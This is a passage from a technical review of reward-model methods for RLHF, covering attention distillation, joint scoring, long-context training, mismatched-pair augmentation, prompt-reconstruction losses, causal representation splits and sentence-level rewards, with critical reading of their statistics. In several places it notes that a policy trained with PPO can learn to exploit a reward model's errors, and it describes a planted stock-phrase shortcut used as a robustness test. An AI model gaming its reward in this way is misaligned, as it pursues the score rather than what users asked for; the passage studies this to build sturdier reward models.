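Subtracting one attention map from another requires maps of the same size. DeBERTa and Llama use different tokenizers, so they divide the same text into different tokens. If Llama produces 100 tokens and DeBERTa 110, one map is 100 by 100 and the other 110 by 110. Zang and colleagues don't explain in the main text how they aligned the maps. One solution would be to combine tokens into words, adding the attention a word's tokens receive and averaging the attention they give.

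The paper's main text also doesn't discuss the teacher's input limit. BERT accepts at most 512 tokens, and developers commonly use DeBERTa with the same limit. A 300-token prompt with two 75-token responses takes 750 tokens because the teacher reads the prompt twice. If Zang and colleagues truncated such inputs, part of the second sequence would have had no target. If they ran the teacher beyond its usual length, its attention might have been unreliable.

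Long documents would make both problems worse. With two copies of a 30,000-token contract, the map for a single attention head would have 3.6 billion entries and take up 7.2 gigabytes at two bytes per entry. Zang and colleagues report that distillation added only 5% to the time per batch and 3% to GPU memory, but those figures wouldn't hold at this length.

The loss also becomes weaker as the sequence grows. Two rows of attention weights can differ by at most $\sqrt2$, so after division by length each block contributes at most $\sqrt{2/n}$ before averaging. This limit is 0.07 for 375 tokens and 0.008 for 30,000. A small loss can still have a useful gradient, but a developer would probably need to increase $\eta$ for long inputs. The teacher was also trained on short sentence pairs, so there is little reason to expect its attention to be good on a contract.

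### Win rates after PPO

Zang and colleagues trained reward models based on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and used them to train policies with PPO. GPT-4o compared the policies on dialogues from HH-RLHF and on summaries of Reddit posts. The table gives interaction distillation's wins and losses per 100 prompts, with the win rate in brackets.

| Opponent | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Summaries |
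|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned starting model | 39–21 (65.00%) | 67–11 (85.90%) | 89–8 (91.75%) |
| DPO | 40–26 (60.61%) | 50–15 (76.92%) | 83–8 (91.21%) |
| Standard reward model | 37–24 (60.66%) | 42–22 (65.63%) | 49–30 (62.03%) |
| WARM | 29–21 (58.00%) | 47–32 (59.49%) | 48–40 (54.55%) |
| InfoRM | 25–19 (56.82%) | 38–28 (57.58%) | 39–35 (52.70%) |

InfoRM is a reward model that tries to discard information irrelevant to the preference. Zang and colleagues also compared their method with two other remedies for noisy data, adaptive margins and label flipping, and it beat both with win rates between 58% and 65%.

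The advantage over the standard reward model adds up to 128 wins and 76 losses, which is very unlikely to be chance. The 102–82 advantage over InfoRM is less certain. The figures are averages over five rounds of 100 prompts, which provide stronger evidence if each round used new prompts. The rounds repeat only the evaluation, so they don't show how much the results would vary if PPO were run again.

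Zang and colleagues report that all differences were significant at the 5% level in Wilcoxon signed-rank tests. This is hard to reconcile with the result against InfoRM on summaries. Even with 500 different prompts, the totals would be 195 wins and 175 losses, and two equally good policies would produce a split at least that uneven about 30% of the time. A one-sided test on the five round averages could reach significance only if interaction distillation led in every round.

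### Accuracy on other preference data

The reward models trained on HH-RLHF also ranked pairs from RMB and the four parts of *RewardBench* (2024). Interaction distillation averaged 69.92% accuracy, compared with 66.50% for the standard model and 68.59% for InfoRM. Reasoning questions account for more than half of the lead over InfoRM, which scored slightly higher on safety. On difficult chat pairs, distillation raised accuracy from 49.99%, about chance, to 54.56%.

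Interaction distillation and AttnRM made similar gains on RMB. Interaction distillation improved on its standard model by 2.4 points for helpfulness and 1.4 for harmlessness, while AttnRM improved on its own by 1.8 and 1.6. Dou is an author of both papers, but neither compares the two methods directly. The main experiments in both papers also don't test whether the trained model switches its preference when the prompt changes, so they don't show whether the gains come from better use of the prompt.

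### What happens without each part

Zang and colleagues removed parts of the method and compared the resulting policies with the standard one. The figures below average helpfulness and harmlessness.

| Version | Win rate against standard | Accuracy on RMB |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 63.1% | 63.6% |
| Without within-sequence blocks | 54.8% | 62.1% |
| Without cross-sequence blocks | 60.7% | 63.0% |
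| BERT as teacher | 63.0% | 63.5% |
| DeBERTa without SNLI training | 57.7% | 61.5% |
| BERT without SNLI training | 58.5% | 61.9% |
| Standard reward model | – | 61.7% |

Removing the within-sequence blocks lowered the win rate by 8.30 points, and removing the cross-sequence blocks lowered it by 2.44. The smaller drop is easily within sampling error, since the difference between two such win rates would have a standard error of about 2.7 points even with 500 prompts per task. A small effect is consistent with how the model works, because attention between responses doesn't directly help a model that scores one response at a time.

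Zang and colleagues conclude that attention to the prompt matters more than attention between the two sequences. But the within-sequence blocks also include attention within the prompt and within the response. In the 375-token example, only 16% of the entries in those blocks represent response tokens attending to the prompt.

The results without SNLI training weaken the architectural explanation. The untuned DeBERTa has the same two-way attention as the tuned one, but with it as the teacher, accuracy on RMB was slightly lower than the standard model's. The win rate stayed above 50%, so its attention may have helped somewhat, but most of the benefit seems to depend on what the teacher learned from comparing sentences.

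A more direct test, which Zang and colleagues did not run, would restrict the within-sequence loss to the connections the mask allows. If this version worked equally well, the reward model would have benefited from better ordinary attention, and the connections the mask blocks would hardly matter.

They did combine interaction distillation with three remedies for noisy data, which raised accuracy on RMB by a further 2.0 to 2.4 points. That is slightly more than the 1.9 points distillation added to the standard model, so the results don't support their claim that attention is a more fundamental limitation than data noise. The gains are also surprisingly large, since without distillation, weight averaging added only 0.5 points and adaptive margins lowered accuracy by 0.5. The paper doesn't explain why the methods should work so much better together.

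### Reading several responses together

A reward model can benefit from attention between responses if it receives them together. An early example is PairRM, an encoder that compares two candidate responses in one input. With 400 million parameters, it was the smallest model that *RewardBench* evaluated. In *RRM*, Liu and colleagues write that pairwise models have outperformed models that score responses separately, and attribute this to the pairwise models' greater flexibility. A pairwise model can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, which is impossible with separate scores because they put all responses in a single order.

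This flexibility makes reinforcement learning more complicated, because a new response needs something to be compared with. *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF* (2025) solves this by comparing each response $y$ with a reference answer $y^*$. A generative reward model judges the pair in both orders, and PPO uses the average as the reward:

$$r = \tfrac12\big[P(y \text{ wins when first}) + P(y \text{ wins when second})\big]$$

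If the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.6, the reward is their average, 0.7, which helps cancel a preference for whichever response comes first. The reference answer creates another difficulty because the policy doesn't have it when writing. A value function predicts the reward poorly without the reference, but giving it the reference means its information no longer matches the policy's.

*You Only Judge Once* needs no reference because it places all the candidate responses after one prompt. The model keeps its causal mask, so later responses can attend to earlier ones but not the reverse. Training shuffles the order of the responses to keep the model from favoring particular positions. A cross-entropy loss trains the model to score the best response highest. With two responses, this loss is the same as the Bradley-Terry loss.

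On six benchmarks of responses to images and video, joint scoring with the Molmo2-4B base model averaged 64.8%, compared with 54.0% for separate scoring. With Qwen3-VL-4B, joint scoring averaged 65.1% and separate scoring 63.0%, but separate scoring was better on three of the six benchmarks. Five of the six joint scores for Qwen are identical to those in the main results table, which presents the final models, so it is unclear whether the joint and separate Qwen models were trained on the same data.

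The Molmo2 models also supplied the reward for GRPO, which suits joint scoring because it already compares several responses to each prompt. The policy's win rate on WildVision, a benchmark of open-ended questions about images, rose from 54.6% to 60.2% with joint scoring and to 55.8% with separate scoring. On LLaVA-Bench, joint scoring raised the score from 92.4 to 97.0, while separate scoring lowered it to 91.6.

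This is the clearest evidence that attention between responses can help reinforcement learning, but it comes from multimodal models. The reward model that scored responses separately was also much less accurate, so the comparison doesn't show whether joint scoring would beat separate scoring at equal accuracy.

Joint scoring was also up to 3.9 times as fast as separate scoring for four responses to a video question. For a 30,000-token contract and four 75-token replies, joint scoring processes 30,300 tokens, while scoring each reply in a separate full pass processes 120,300. A causal model that scores replies separately could save nearly as much by reusing the prompt's hidden states.

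### Encoder reward models

In *Tiny Reward Models*, Pan (2025) trained reward models from ModernBERT, an encoder with two-way attention. The model reads an instruction, two responses, and a statement that the better option is choice "[MASK]", then predicts the missing label. This worked much better than attaching an ordinary classification head.

Pan trained separate models with 400 million parameters for chat, reasoning and safety. The table compares their accuracy on *RewardBench* with that of three other models.

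| Model | Chat | Reasoning | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT, one model per subject | 78.8% | 91.2% | 89.3% |
| ModernBERT, one model for all | 71.0% | 76.7% | 79.2% |
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 82.8% | 38.5% | 73.4% |
| Llama3-SteerLM-RM (70B) | 89.7% | 90.6% | 92.8% |

The specialist models nearly match a much larger decoder on two subjects, but they read both responses together, while the benchmark normally has models score each response separately. Pan acknowledges that this makes the comparison unequal. Specialisation also matters, as the specialists averaged 86.4% and the single model for all three subjects averaged 75.6%.

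OpenAssistant's DeBERTa model also has two-way attention, but it did worse than guessing on reasoning. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports its best result with a DeBERTa-v3 reward model, though it combined the model with structured features. Neither result isolates the effect of two-way attention, which would require training models of the same size on the same data, with and without the causal mask.

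Encoders also have shorter input limits than many current decoders. According to *skLEP* (2025), a benchmark for Slovak language models, ModernBERT's native limit is 8,192 tokens. ModernBERT alternates between local and global attention, so in some layers tokens attend only to nearby text. Pan did not use the models in RLHF and suggests them mainly for tasks such as filtering data, where running a large reward model is a recurring cost.

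*Preference Transformer* (2023) combines one-way and two-way attention. A causal transformer processes the sequence first, then a final layer without a mask gives each step an importance weight that can depend on later steps. The score is the weighted sum of the steps' rewards. A developer could use this design to keep a pretrained decoder and add two-way attention on top, but it was built for sequences of states and actions, not text.

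### A separate attention total for the prompt

Cross-attention takes queries from one text and keys and values from another, which connects the response to the prompt more directly. *SyRuP* (Kim, Kang and Kim, 2026) applies it to system prompts, the standing instructions that developers give a language model. Its reward head takes queries from the user's message and the response so far, and keys and values from the system prompt alone.

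The softmax therefore runs only over the system prompt, so a longer response doesn't reduce the prompt's share of attention. The 100-token prompt that got only a tenth of the attention when followed by a 900-token response would get all of it in this head. Attention is still diluted within the prompt, because one clause in a 30,000-token contract shares it with the rest of the contract.

A separate total doesn't prevent prompt neglect either. A small network in the head combines the cross-attention output with the hidden states of the message and response, and this network could still learn to ignore the system prompt.

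Kim and colleagues trained the head on about 65,000 preference pairs with system prompts, leaving the language model unchanged, and used the head's scores to rerank the most likely next tokens. GPT-4o-mini rated how well the responses followed their system prompts from 1 to 5. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the average rating rose from 3.25 to 3.95, compared with 3.74 for the best competing method. For Llama-3.1-8B, it rose from 3.91 to 4.32.

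Part of the improvement may come from a second signal, which measures how much each token's logit changes when a neutral prompt replaces the system prompt. The head steered a fixed model during generation, so these results don't show how the head would perform as a reward in PPO, where a policy could learn to exploit its errors.

*A Self-Supervised Reinforcement Learning Approach for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2025) uses the policy's own attention to the prompt as the reward instead of a learned reward model. Its follow-up, *History-Aware Cross-Attention Reinforcement* (2025), explains the reward's two main parts, coverage and focus. Coverage is high when the response keeps attending to important prompt tokens, and focus is high when attention at each step is concentrated on a few tokens. PPO then trains the policy to increase this reward without human labels.

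This assumes that attending to the prompt is a sign of a good answer. The curt reply to the customer repeats both "Order #123" and "shipped", so it could score well on coverage and focus while giving the customer no new information. If it did score well, PPO would make such replies more likely.

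## Do remedies that leave attention unsupervised work?

Several of these remedies improve reward models, but no experiment shows that they reduce dilution. Training on long prompts mostly teaches generative models to return usable verdicts. Methods that tie the score to the prompt weaken the learned shortcut, though some of their gains come from removing length bias. Scoring a response sentence by sentence gives reinforcement learning more frequent rewards, but it may not change how the reward model uses the prompt.

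### Building long examples from short ones

Extending a reward model's context window is the least compute-intensive way to make it accept long prompts. YaRN does this by rescaling the rotation angles that encode position, so that distant tokens get angles within the range used in training. Tang and colleagues used it to extend Con-J's window from 32K to 128K tokens, and also tried ordinary fine-tuning on long inputs. Both methods raised accuracy somewhat on Long-RewardBench but clearly lowered it on RewardBench, where prompts are short. Tang and colleagues call YaRN training-free in the main text, but in an appendix they describe training every model in the comparison on the same long preference data, so the effect of rescaling alone is unclear.

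Their own method, LongRM, starts from the labels. Even a strong language model often misjudges responses to a 100,000-token prompt, so its verdicts would make poor training data. LongRM therefore gets the verdict first and adds the length afterwards:

1. Tang and colleagues identify the passages that the judgment depends on and set the rest of the text aside.
2. Weaker models answer the question from a long prompt, which produces responses of mixed quality.
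3. A stronger model judges the responses from the critical passages, the question and a reference answer.
4. The discarded text goes back in until the prompt reaches the target length, and the verdict stays the same.

In the contract example, the stronger model would compare each reply with the notice clause alone, and LongRM would learn to reach the same verdict from the whole contract. The verdict remains valid only if the rest of the contract doesn't change the answer. If a later amendment shortened the notice period and the first step left it out, training would reward the wrong reply.

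Some of the examples are easier than a real contract. For code, Tang and colleagues embed a snippet in unrelated code, and for safety they place a short narrative in neutral text. This filler contains few close distractors. For summaries, the appendix describes the surrounding document as "masked or neutral". If the document is masked, the model gets no practice at finding relevant text in a long input.

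### Making the verdict match the explanation

After this fine-tuning, a generative model can still argue for one response and then choose the other. A further training stage targets this inconsistency. Tang and colleagues split each comparison into two scoring tasks, one for each response, and have several strong reward models give scores and explanations. Explanations that agree with the majority become winning judgments, and those that disagree become losing ones. LongRM then learns to prefer the winning judgment $J_w$ to $V$ losing judgments $J_l$:

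$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|J_w|}\log\pi(J_w) - \frac{\beta}{V|J_l|}\sum_{j=1}^{V}\log\pi\big(J_l^{(j)}\big) - \gamma\right)$$

Here $\pi(J)$ is the probability that the model writes judgment $J$ given the question, context and responses, and $|J|$ is the judgment's length in tokens. Dividing by length keeps a judgment from scoring higher merely because it is short.

Tang and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.5, the margin $\gamma$ to 2.5 and $V$ to 2. Suppose the tokens of the winning judgment have an average log-probability of −0.5 and those of the losing ones −1.5. The expression in brackets is then $0.5 \times 1 - 2.5 = -2$, and the loss is 2.1. The expression reaches zero only when the average gap is 5, which means the winning judgment's tokens are typically about 150 times as probable as those of the losing ones. Training therefore keeps lowering the probability of the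 losing judgments long after the model has begun to prefer the winning one.

The paper calls this stage reinforcement learning, but the model learns from a fixed set of judgments, as in DPO. About 93% of the examples in this stage come from two public collections of ordinary preference data, which probably helps the model keep its accuracy on short prompts.

### What the long-context training changed

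Con-J's overall average on Long-RewardBench rose from 27.5 to 43.7, slightly above Qwen2.5-72B (42.7) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (40.9). This average includes rankings of two to four responses. On pairs alone, Con-J's mean over the seven tasks rose from 39% to 59%. The table shows accuracy on pairs by prompt length before and after both stages, with the RewardBench average in the last column.

| Model | 4K | 8K | 16K | 32K | 64K | 128K | RewardBench |
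|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Con-J (7B), before | 65.4 | 55.0 | 27.4 | 16.8 | 19.0 | 0.8 | 84.4 |
| Con-J, after | 65.4 | 55.4 | 54.8 | 48.2 | 52.6 | 73.9 | 84.3 |
| Selene-Mini (8B), before | 58.0 | 58.0 | 51.0 | 56.0 | 59.0 | 57.0 | 82.1 |
| Selene-Mini, after | 64.1 | 53.4 | 63.0 | 58.4 | 62.9 | 81.7 | 82.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, before | 53.9 | 48.2 | 34.9 | 23.4 | 44.8 | 25.2 | 81.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, after | 60.3 | 51.8 | 55.5 | 53.3 | 64.7 | 87.0 | 78.1 |

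Con-J gained almost nothing at 4K and 8K but 73 points at 128K, where it had probably returned almost no valid verdicts before. Selene-Mini, whose accuracy had not collapsed, gained only 7 points on average. Much of the improvement therefore looks like better output formatting. Formatting may not explain all of it, because Selene-Mini rose from 57.0% to 81.7% at 128K. About 30% of its earlier verdicts would have to have been invalid for formatting alone to explain that rise.

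The results for discriminative models support the same conclusion. Tang and colleagues trained GRM-Llama3-8B and Skywork-Reward-V2 on their long-context data, and each gained about 2 points. These models have no output format to learn, so their gains may better reflect the training's effect on judgment itself. Tang and colleagues suggest that the gains were small because strong models had little room to improve and the long training set was small. The first explanation doesn't fit GRM, which ranked only about 56% of the pairs correctly before this training.

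Qwen3-8B improved on long prompts but got worse on short ones, falling from 81.5% to 78.1% on RewardBench. The drop came mainly from difficult chat pairs, where accuracy fell from 64.9% to 59.0%, and from reasoning, where it fell from 81.1% to 75.9%. Tang and colleagues attribute the drop to the model's high starting score and its sensitivity to unfamiliar fine-tuning data. But Con-J started with a higher score and lost almost nothing, so the starting score can't fully explain the drop.

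None of these figures shows whether LongRM reduces dilution. Training a model to find a critical passage among thousands of other tokens could teach its attention heads to widen the gap between relevant and irrelevant logits. But the paper's comparison of attention with gradients covers existing models, and a higher benchmark score could come from either a wider logit gap or better formatting.

Tang and colleagues also tested LongRM as a source of training data, though not in RLHF. A language model wrote two answers to each of 4,000 long prompts, the trained Con-J picked the better one, and the language model then learned to imitate the picked answers. Its scores on LongBench, a set of 12 long-context tasks, rose during this training but fell when it learned from the dataset's own answers instead.

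That contrast is weak evidence about the reward model, because training a language model on its own answers disturbs its existing abilities less than training it on answers from another source. The comparison with a short-context reward model is fairer, since both methods use the language model's own answers, and LongRM did much better there too. However, the prompts came from LongMIT, which also supplied part of LongRM's training data. Picking the better of two answers is also a less demanding test of a reward model than PPO, where thousands of updates can lead a policy to exploit the reward model's errors.

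### Pairing responses with the wrong prompt

Long training data won't cure a shortcut that already works on short prompts. *RRM* attacks the shortcut by adding the examples that ordinary preference data leave out. For each preference pair, Liu and colleagues draw two other pairs from the dataset at random. This gives six responses for one prompt: two written for it and four written for something else. Besides the original pair, the six responses form 14 new pairs, labelled by simple rules:

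- Eight pairs combine one of the prompt's own responses with a response to another prompt, and the prompt's own response wins.
- Six pairs combine two responses to other prompts, and the label is a tie.

Suppose the prompt is the complaint about order #123 and the two borrowed responses are an essay on pineapple pizza and a list of gaming laptops. Neither helps the customer, so a reward model that prefers the essay because it is longer now makes an error.

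Liu and colleagues' filtering of these pairs also gives a rough measure of prompt neglect. They ran an ordinary reward model on a random half of the new pairs, about 4.9 million, and kept those where its predicted probability was off by at least 0.2. The training set grew from 700,000 pairs to 2.4 million, so the ordinary model was off by that much on roughly a third of the pairs it was run on. Ties made up 43% of the sample and probably most of these errors, because the other pairs only required preferring an on-topic response to an off-topic one, which is easy. If so, the model often scored one response clearly above the other when both were useless for the prompt.

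The table compares RewardBench accuracy for models based on Gemma-2-9B. It includes results from Lu and colleagues, who reproduced RRM on a tenth of the data to compare it with their own method, CARP.

| Reward model | Chat | Difficult chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (Liu and colleagues) | 97.8% | 51.5% | 78.5% | 94.6% |
| RRM (Liu and colleagues) | 96.5% | 65.6% | 83.9% | 90.6% |
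| Standard (Lu and colleagues) | 96.4% | 63.4% | 89.7% | 82.9% |
| RRM (Lu and colleagues) | 97.2% | 68.0% | 81.0% | 91.4% |
| CARP | 94.7% | 68.9% | 88.2% | 89.9% |

In the original experiment, RRM raised the unweighted average from 80.61% to 84.15%, although the reasoning score fell by 4 points. Liu and colleagues suggest that maths and code are less affected by artifacts such as length. The tie labels may also lower the reasoning score. A correct solution to another problem is still better mathematics than a wrong one, but a tie label trains the model to disregard the difference.

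That can't be the whole explanation, because in the reproduction the reasoning score rose by 8.5 points and the safety score fell by almost 9. Lu and colleagues used a Bradley-Terry model, which has no outcome for a tie, so they penalised the squared difference between the two scores instead. Only the gain on difficult chat pairs appears in both experiments.

Liu and colleagues then used DPO to train policies on pairs of responses chosen by each reward model. Gemma-2-9B wrote five responses to each prompt, and the reward model chose the best and worst. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of open-ended requests, the win rate against GPT-4, adjusted for response length, rose from 33.5% with the standard reward model to 52.5% with RRM. The MT-bench score rose from 7.27 to 8.31.

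Much of this gain may come from removing length bias. A policy trained with ODIN, a reward model that separates out only the effect of length, reached 48.3% on AlpacaEval 2 and 8.39 on MT-bench. Leaving out the ties also made little difference, with scores of 51.7% and 8.44.

Mismatched pairs force a reward model to use the prompt, and Singhal and colleagues found that a simpler version weakened the link between score and length. But a randomly borrowed response is usually far off topic, so a model can learn to reject it by comparing its topic with the prompt's and still overlook that the customer in the laptop conversation wanted a machine for office work. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) introduces Crome, which instead generates synthetic answers, using a causal graph to guide both the answers and their labels.

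### Finding the part of a gap that ignores the prompt

Changing the prompt while keeping the responses fixed can also show how much of a reward model's preference does not depend on the prompt. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) did this using other prompts from the same dataset. With QRM-Llama3-8B, a reward model that does well on common benchmarks, the reward gaps between chosen and rejected responses still centred on their original values. This is better evidence than a single score that barely moves, because gaps are comparable across prompts. Part of a persistent gap could still be legitimate, for example if one response is offensive under any prompt.

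To measure this prompt-free gap, Mao and colleagues look for the number $\Delta_{\text{free}}$ that, once subtracted, leaves the model with no overall preference between the two responses:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \mid y_1,y_2}\Big[\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)-\Delta_{\text{free}}\big)\Big] = \tfrac12$$

The average covers prompts that could have led to both responses. It falls steadily as $\Delta_{\text{free}}$ rises, so a binary search can find the right value without training another model. Suppose the apologetic reply scores 1.0 higher than the curt one under the customer's original complaint, and 0.8 and 0.6 higher under two other equally likely prompts. The search returns 0.8, which leaves a prompt-related gap of 0.2 for the original complaint.

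Mao and colleagues use information theory to define the split between prompt-related and prompt-free preferences. The two must share no information, and of the splits that meet this condition, they choose the one that leaves the most information in the prompt-related preference. Without the second condition, two infinite constants that cancel each other would also count as a solution.

The hard part is deciding which prompts could have led to the responses. Mao and colleagues sample prompts from the dataset and weight each by the probability of the two responses given that prompt. This could fail when the responses are specific. Few prompts other than the customer's complaint would produce two replies about a late parcel, so that complaint might receive nearly all the weight, and the search would then count almost the whole gap as prompt-free. The extent of this problem depends on how they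 approximate the weights.

In each round, the reward model then trains on the pairs with a small prompt-free gap, and the others return to a buffer for later. This keeps the model from strengthening a preference that style alone produces. But it adds no new evidence about the prompt, and many of the pairs that style doesn't decide may have unreliable labels.

Mao and colleagues report better generalisation and alignment than strong baselines. In their toy examples, the prompt-free gap follows biases about the responses, as intended. The method targets the learned shortcut. If dilution had removed the prompt's influence on a long input, the prompt-free gap would be large, but postponing the pair wouldn't restore the lost information.

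### Reconstructing the prompt from the response

CARP asks how much of the prompt can be recovered from a response. Lu and colleagues represent the prompt by the hidden state of its last token in layer 14 of Llama-3-8B. They represent the response by a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes a hidden state with a small number of active features, here 192. A linear decoder then predicts the prompt's vector $x$ from the response's features $u$, and the squared error measures how badly the response matches the prompt:

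$$s(u,x) = \lVert Lu + b - x \rVert^2$$

The decoder learns from 20,000 prompts with four responses each. Content that the four responses share should reflect what the user wanted, while differences in tone and length should average out. The supporting proof assumes that these stylistic features are independent of the prompt, which is only partly true because some prompts call for long answers.

During reward model training, the difference in error enters the Bradley-Terry loss:

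$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(r_w - r_l + k(s_w - s_l)\big)$$

Suppose the apologetic reply leads by 1.0 and matches the complaint better, so that $k(s_w - s_l) = -0.5$. The loss is then 0.47 instead of 0.31, and training has to widen the gap to 1.5 to bring the loss back to 0.31. If the chosen reply matches worse, a gap smaller than 1.0 gives the same loss. The error is used only in training, and the finished reward model runs as usual.

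Judging by the published settings, the term may work more crudely than this. For the 9-billion-parameter model, $k$ is 64,000, so an error difference of 0.0001 shifts the gap by 6.4. About 7% of the training pairs had differences above 0.005, which would shift it by more than 320. If the values are on the same scale, pairs whose chosen response matches better would get a full gradient, and most of the others almost none. CARP would then act largely as a filter on the training data. Dropping the same number of pairs at random would show how much the reconstruction error contributes.

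On RewardBench, CARP raised the 9-billion-parameter model's weighted accuracy from 83.22% to 86.83%, compared with 85.93% for the reproduced RRM. Most of CARP's gain came from reasoning, the largest category, and the unweighted average rose by 2.3 points. With a 2-billion-parameter model, RRM scored slightly higher than CARP, 75.51% to 74.54%.

Lu and colleagues also tested the decoder directly on 300 preference pairs. They had GPT-4o-mini rewrite each chosen response to be longer or more sycophantic while keeping its facts. The decoder gave the original a lower error than the rewrite 87.7% of the time. This shows that the error is sensitive to style, which may help against length bias. Lu and colleagues take it as a sign that the error measures the prompt's intent, but a measure of intent alone should rate the two responses equally if they answer the same question with the same facts. The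 test therefore doesn't show that the error reflects how well a response answers the prompt.

The decoder picked the chosen response over the rejected one only 48.7% of the time. Lu and colleagues see this as evidence that the error adds information independent of human preference. The result would also be expected when both responses are on topic, as in the order complaint, where either reply would reveal that the prompt is about a delivery. It fits poorly with their argument that CARP widens the gap between good and bad responses, which assumes that chosen responses usually match the prompt better. In the training data, chosen responses had only slightly lower errors.

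The tests with off-topic rewrites are more relevant to prompt neglect. For helpfulness prompts, Lu and colleagues compared a lengthened response with an equally polite long version that drifted slightly off topic. The standard reward model preferred the on-topic version 50.0% of the time, no better than chance. CARP preferred it 64.2% of the time, so it still missed more than a third of the drifts. When long and short versions had the same content, the standard model apparently chose the short one in only 24.6% of cases, and CARP in 48.0%, which is close to an even split.

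Refusals are a problem for this method because a dangerous answer to a question about making a weapon reveals the prompt better than a polite refusal does. Lu and colleagues therefore switch the extra term off when the chosen response's error exceeds the rejected one's by more than 0.005. Accuracy on safety still fell, from 89.7% to 88.2% for the larger model and from 83.2% to 79.1% for the smaller one. They also note that an on-topic answer with false facts can get a low error, and that they worked mainly with single-turn prompts.

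CARP addresses the learned shortcut, at least at the level of topics, but it is poorly suited to dilution because its target is a single vector. The vector for a 30,000-token contract might encode that the text is a contract but not that the notice period is 60 days. Lu and colleagues used the reward model to pick the best of eight responses, not to train a policy. The length-controlled win rate rose from 48.3% to 49.9%, and the ordinary win rate stayed at 41.0%.

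### Removing shortcuts from the hidden state

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests its reward model by training a policy with PPO, which is a stronger test than best-of-N selection. Its method, CausalRM, splits the reward model's final hidden state into two parts and computes the score from only one of them. A second network tries to predict human preferences from the other part, and training changes the hidden state so that this network fails. The two parts together must still be enough to reconstruct the original hidden state.

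On HH-RLHF, CausalRM's accuracy was 72.3%, against 70.6% for a standard reward model. The difference after PPO was much larger. With Qwen3-Max as judge, the CausalRM policy won 54.8% of comparisons with the standard policy and lost 12.1%, a win rate of 82% excluding ties. On other datasets the win rate was 76%. Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment three times, so the result is less likely to be due to luck. The figures can't be compared directly with those for AttnRM, because the base model and the judge were different.

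They also planted a shortcut by adding a stock opening phrase to 80% of chosen and 20% of rejected training responses. On test pairs where the phrase appeared at random, the standard model lost 11.4 points of accuracy, while CausalRM lost only 1.7.

It's less clear why the method works. If length predicts the labels, the adversarial network will tend to use it, and training will remove length information from the unused part of the hidden state. Because the hidden state must still be reconstructed, that information could then move into the part that feeds the score. Nothing in the loss identifies length as a shortcut. A limit on how much information the scoring part can hold may matter more. InfoRM, which has such a limit but no split, lost only 4.0 points in the same test.

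CausalRM also has no term that ties the score to the prompt. It can make a reward model rely less on length or a stock phrase, but Yang and colleagues don't test whether preferences switch when the prompt changes.

### Scoring a response sentence by sentence

Long responses raise a different difficulty for reinforcement learning. A policy may write 30 sentences and receive one score at the end, with no indication of which sentences earned it. Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference*, address this by reading a score after every sentence. A sentence's own reward is the change it causes:

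$$\hat r_i = r_i - r_{i-1}, \qquad r(x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\hat r_i$$

Here $r_i$ is the score after sentence $i$, and $r_0$ is the score of the prompt alone. A small attention layer computes the weights $w_i$ with its own softmax over sentences. Its query comes from the end of the full response and its keys from the end of each sentence. Since the weighted sum is a single number, the model can still train on ordinary preference pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss.

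Suppose the score is 0 after the prompt, then 0.6, 0.4 and 1.0 after each of three sentences. The rewards are the changes in score, 0.6, −0.2 and 0.6, so the second sentence made the response worse. If the rewards are weighted equally, the intermediate scores cancel and only the final 1.0 matters, as in an ordinary reward model. In the experiments, equal weights gave 78.00% accuracy on RewardBench, the same as the ordinary model. Learned weights raised it to 80.72%. Most of the gain came from reasoning, where accuracy rose from 81.8% to 88.9%.

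Reading scores early in a response could reduce how much a long response dilutes attention to the prompt. If attention were proportional to length, a 100-token prompt would get 80% of it at the end of a 25-token first sentence, but only 10% at the end of a 900-token response, so the early scores would depend more on the prompt. Reading scores early wouldn't reduce dilution within a long prompt such as the contract. Qiu and colleagues did not vary the length of prompts or responses, so their results don't test either case.

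The method doesn't target the learned shortcut. Nothing in the loss prevents the model from rewarding every polite sentence, whatever the prompt. In one example, though, a student asks whether to drop out of college, and the model rewards practical suggestions more than a complaint that hardly addresses the question.

Qiu and colleagues did train policies by reinforcement learning, giving each sentence's reward at its last token. On 805 AlpacaEval prompts, with DeepSeek-V3 as judge, this policy beat one trained with an ordinary reward model 58.5% of the time. After controlling for length, it won 51.4% of the time, a margin well within sampling error, so much of the advantage may come from longer responses. They also trained a policy on the same sentence rewards combined into one score at the end of the response. The policy trained on separate rewards beat it in 55.8% of comparisons, or 53.4%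 after controlling for length. More frequent rewards may therefore help a little even when the reward model stays the same.
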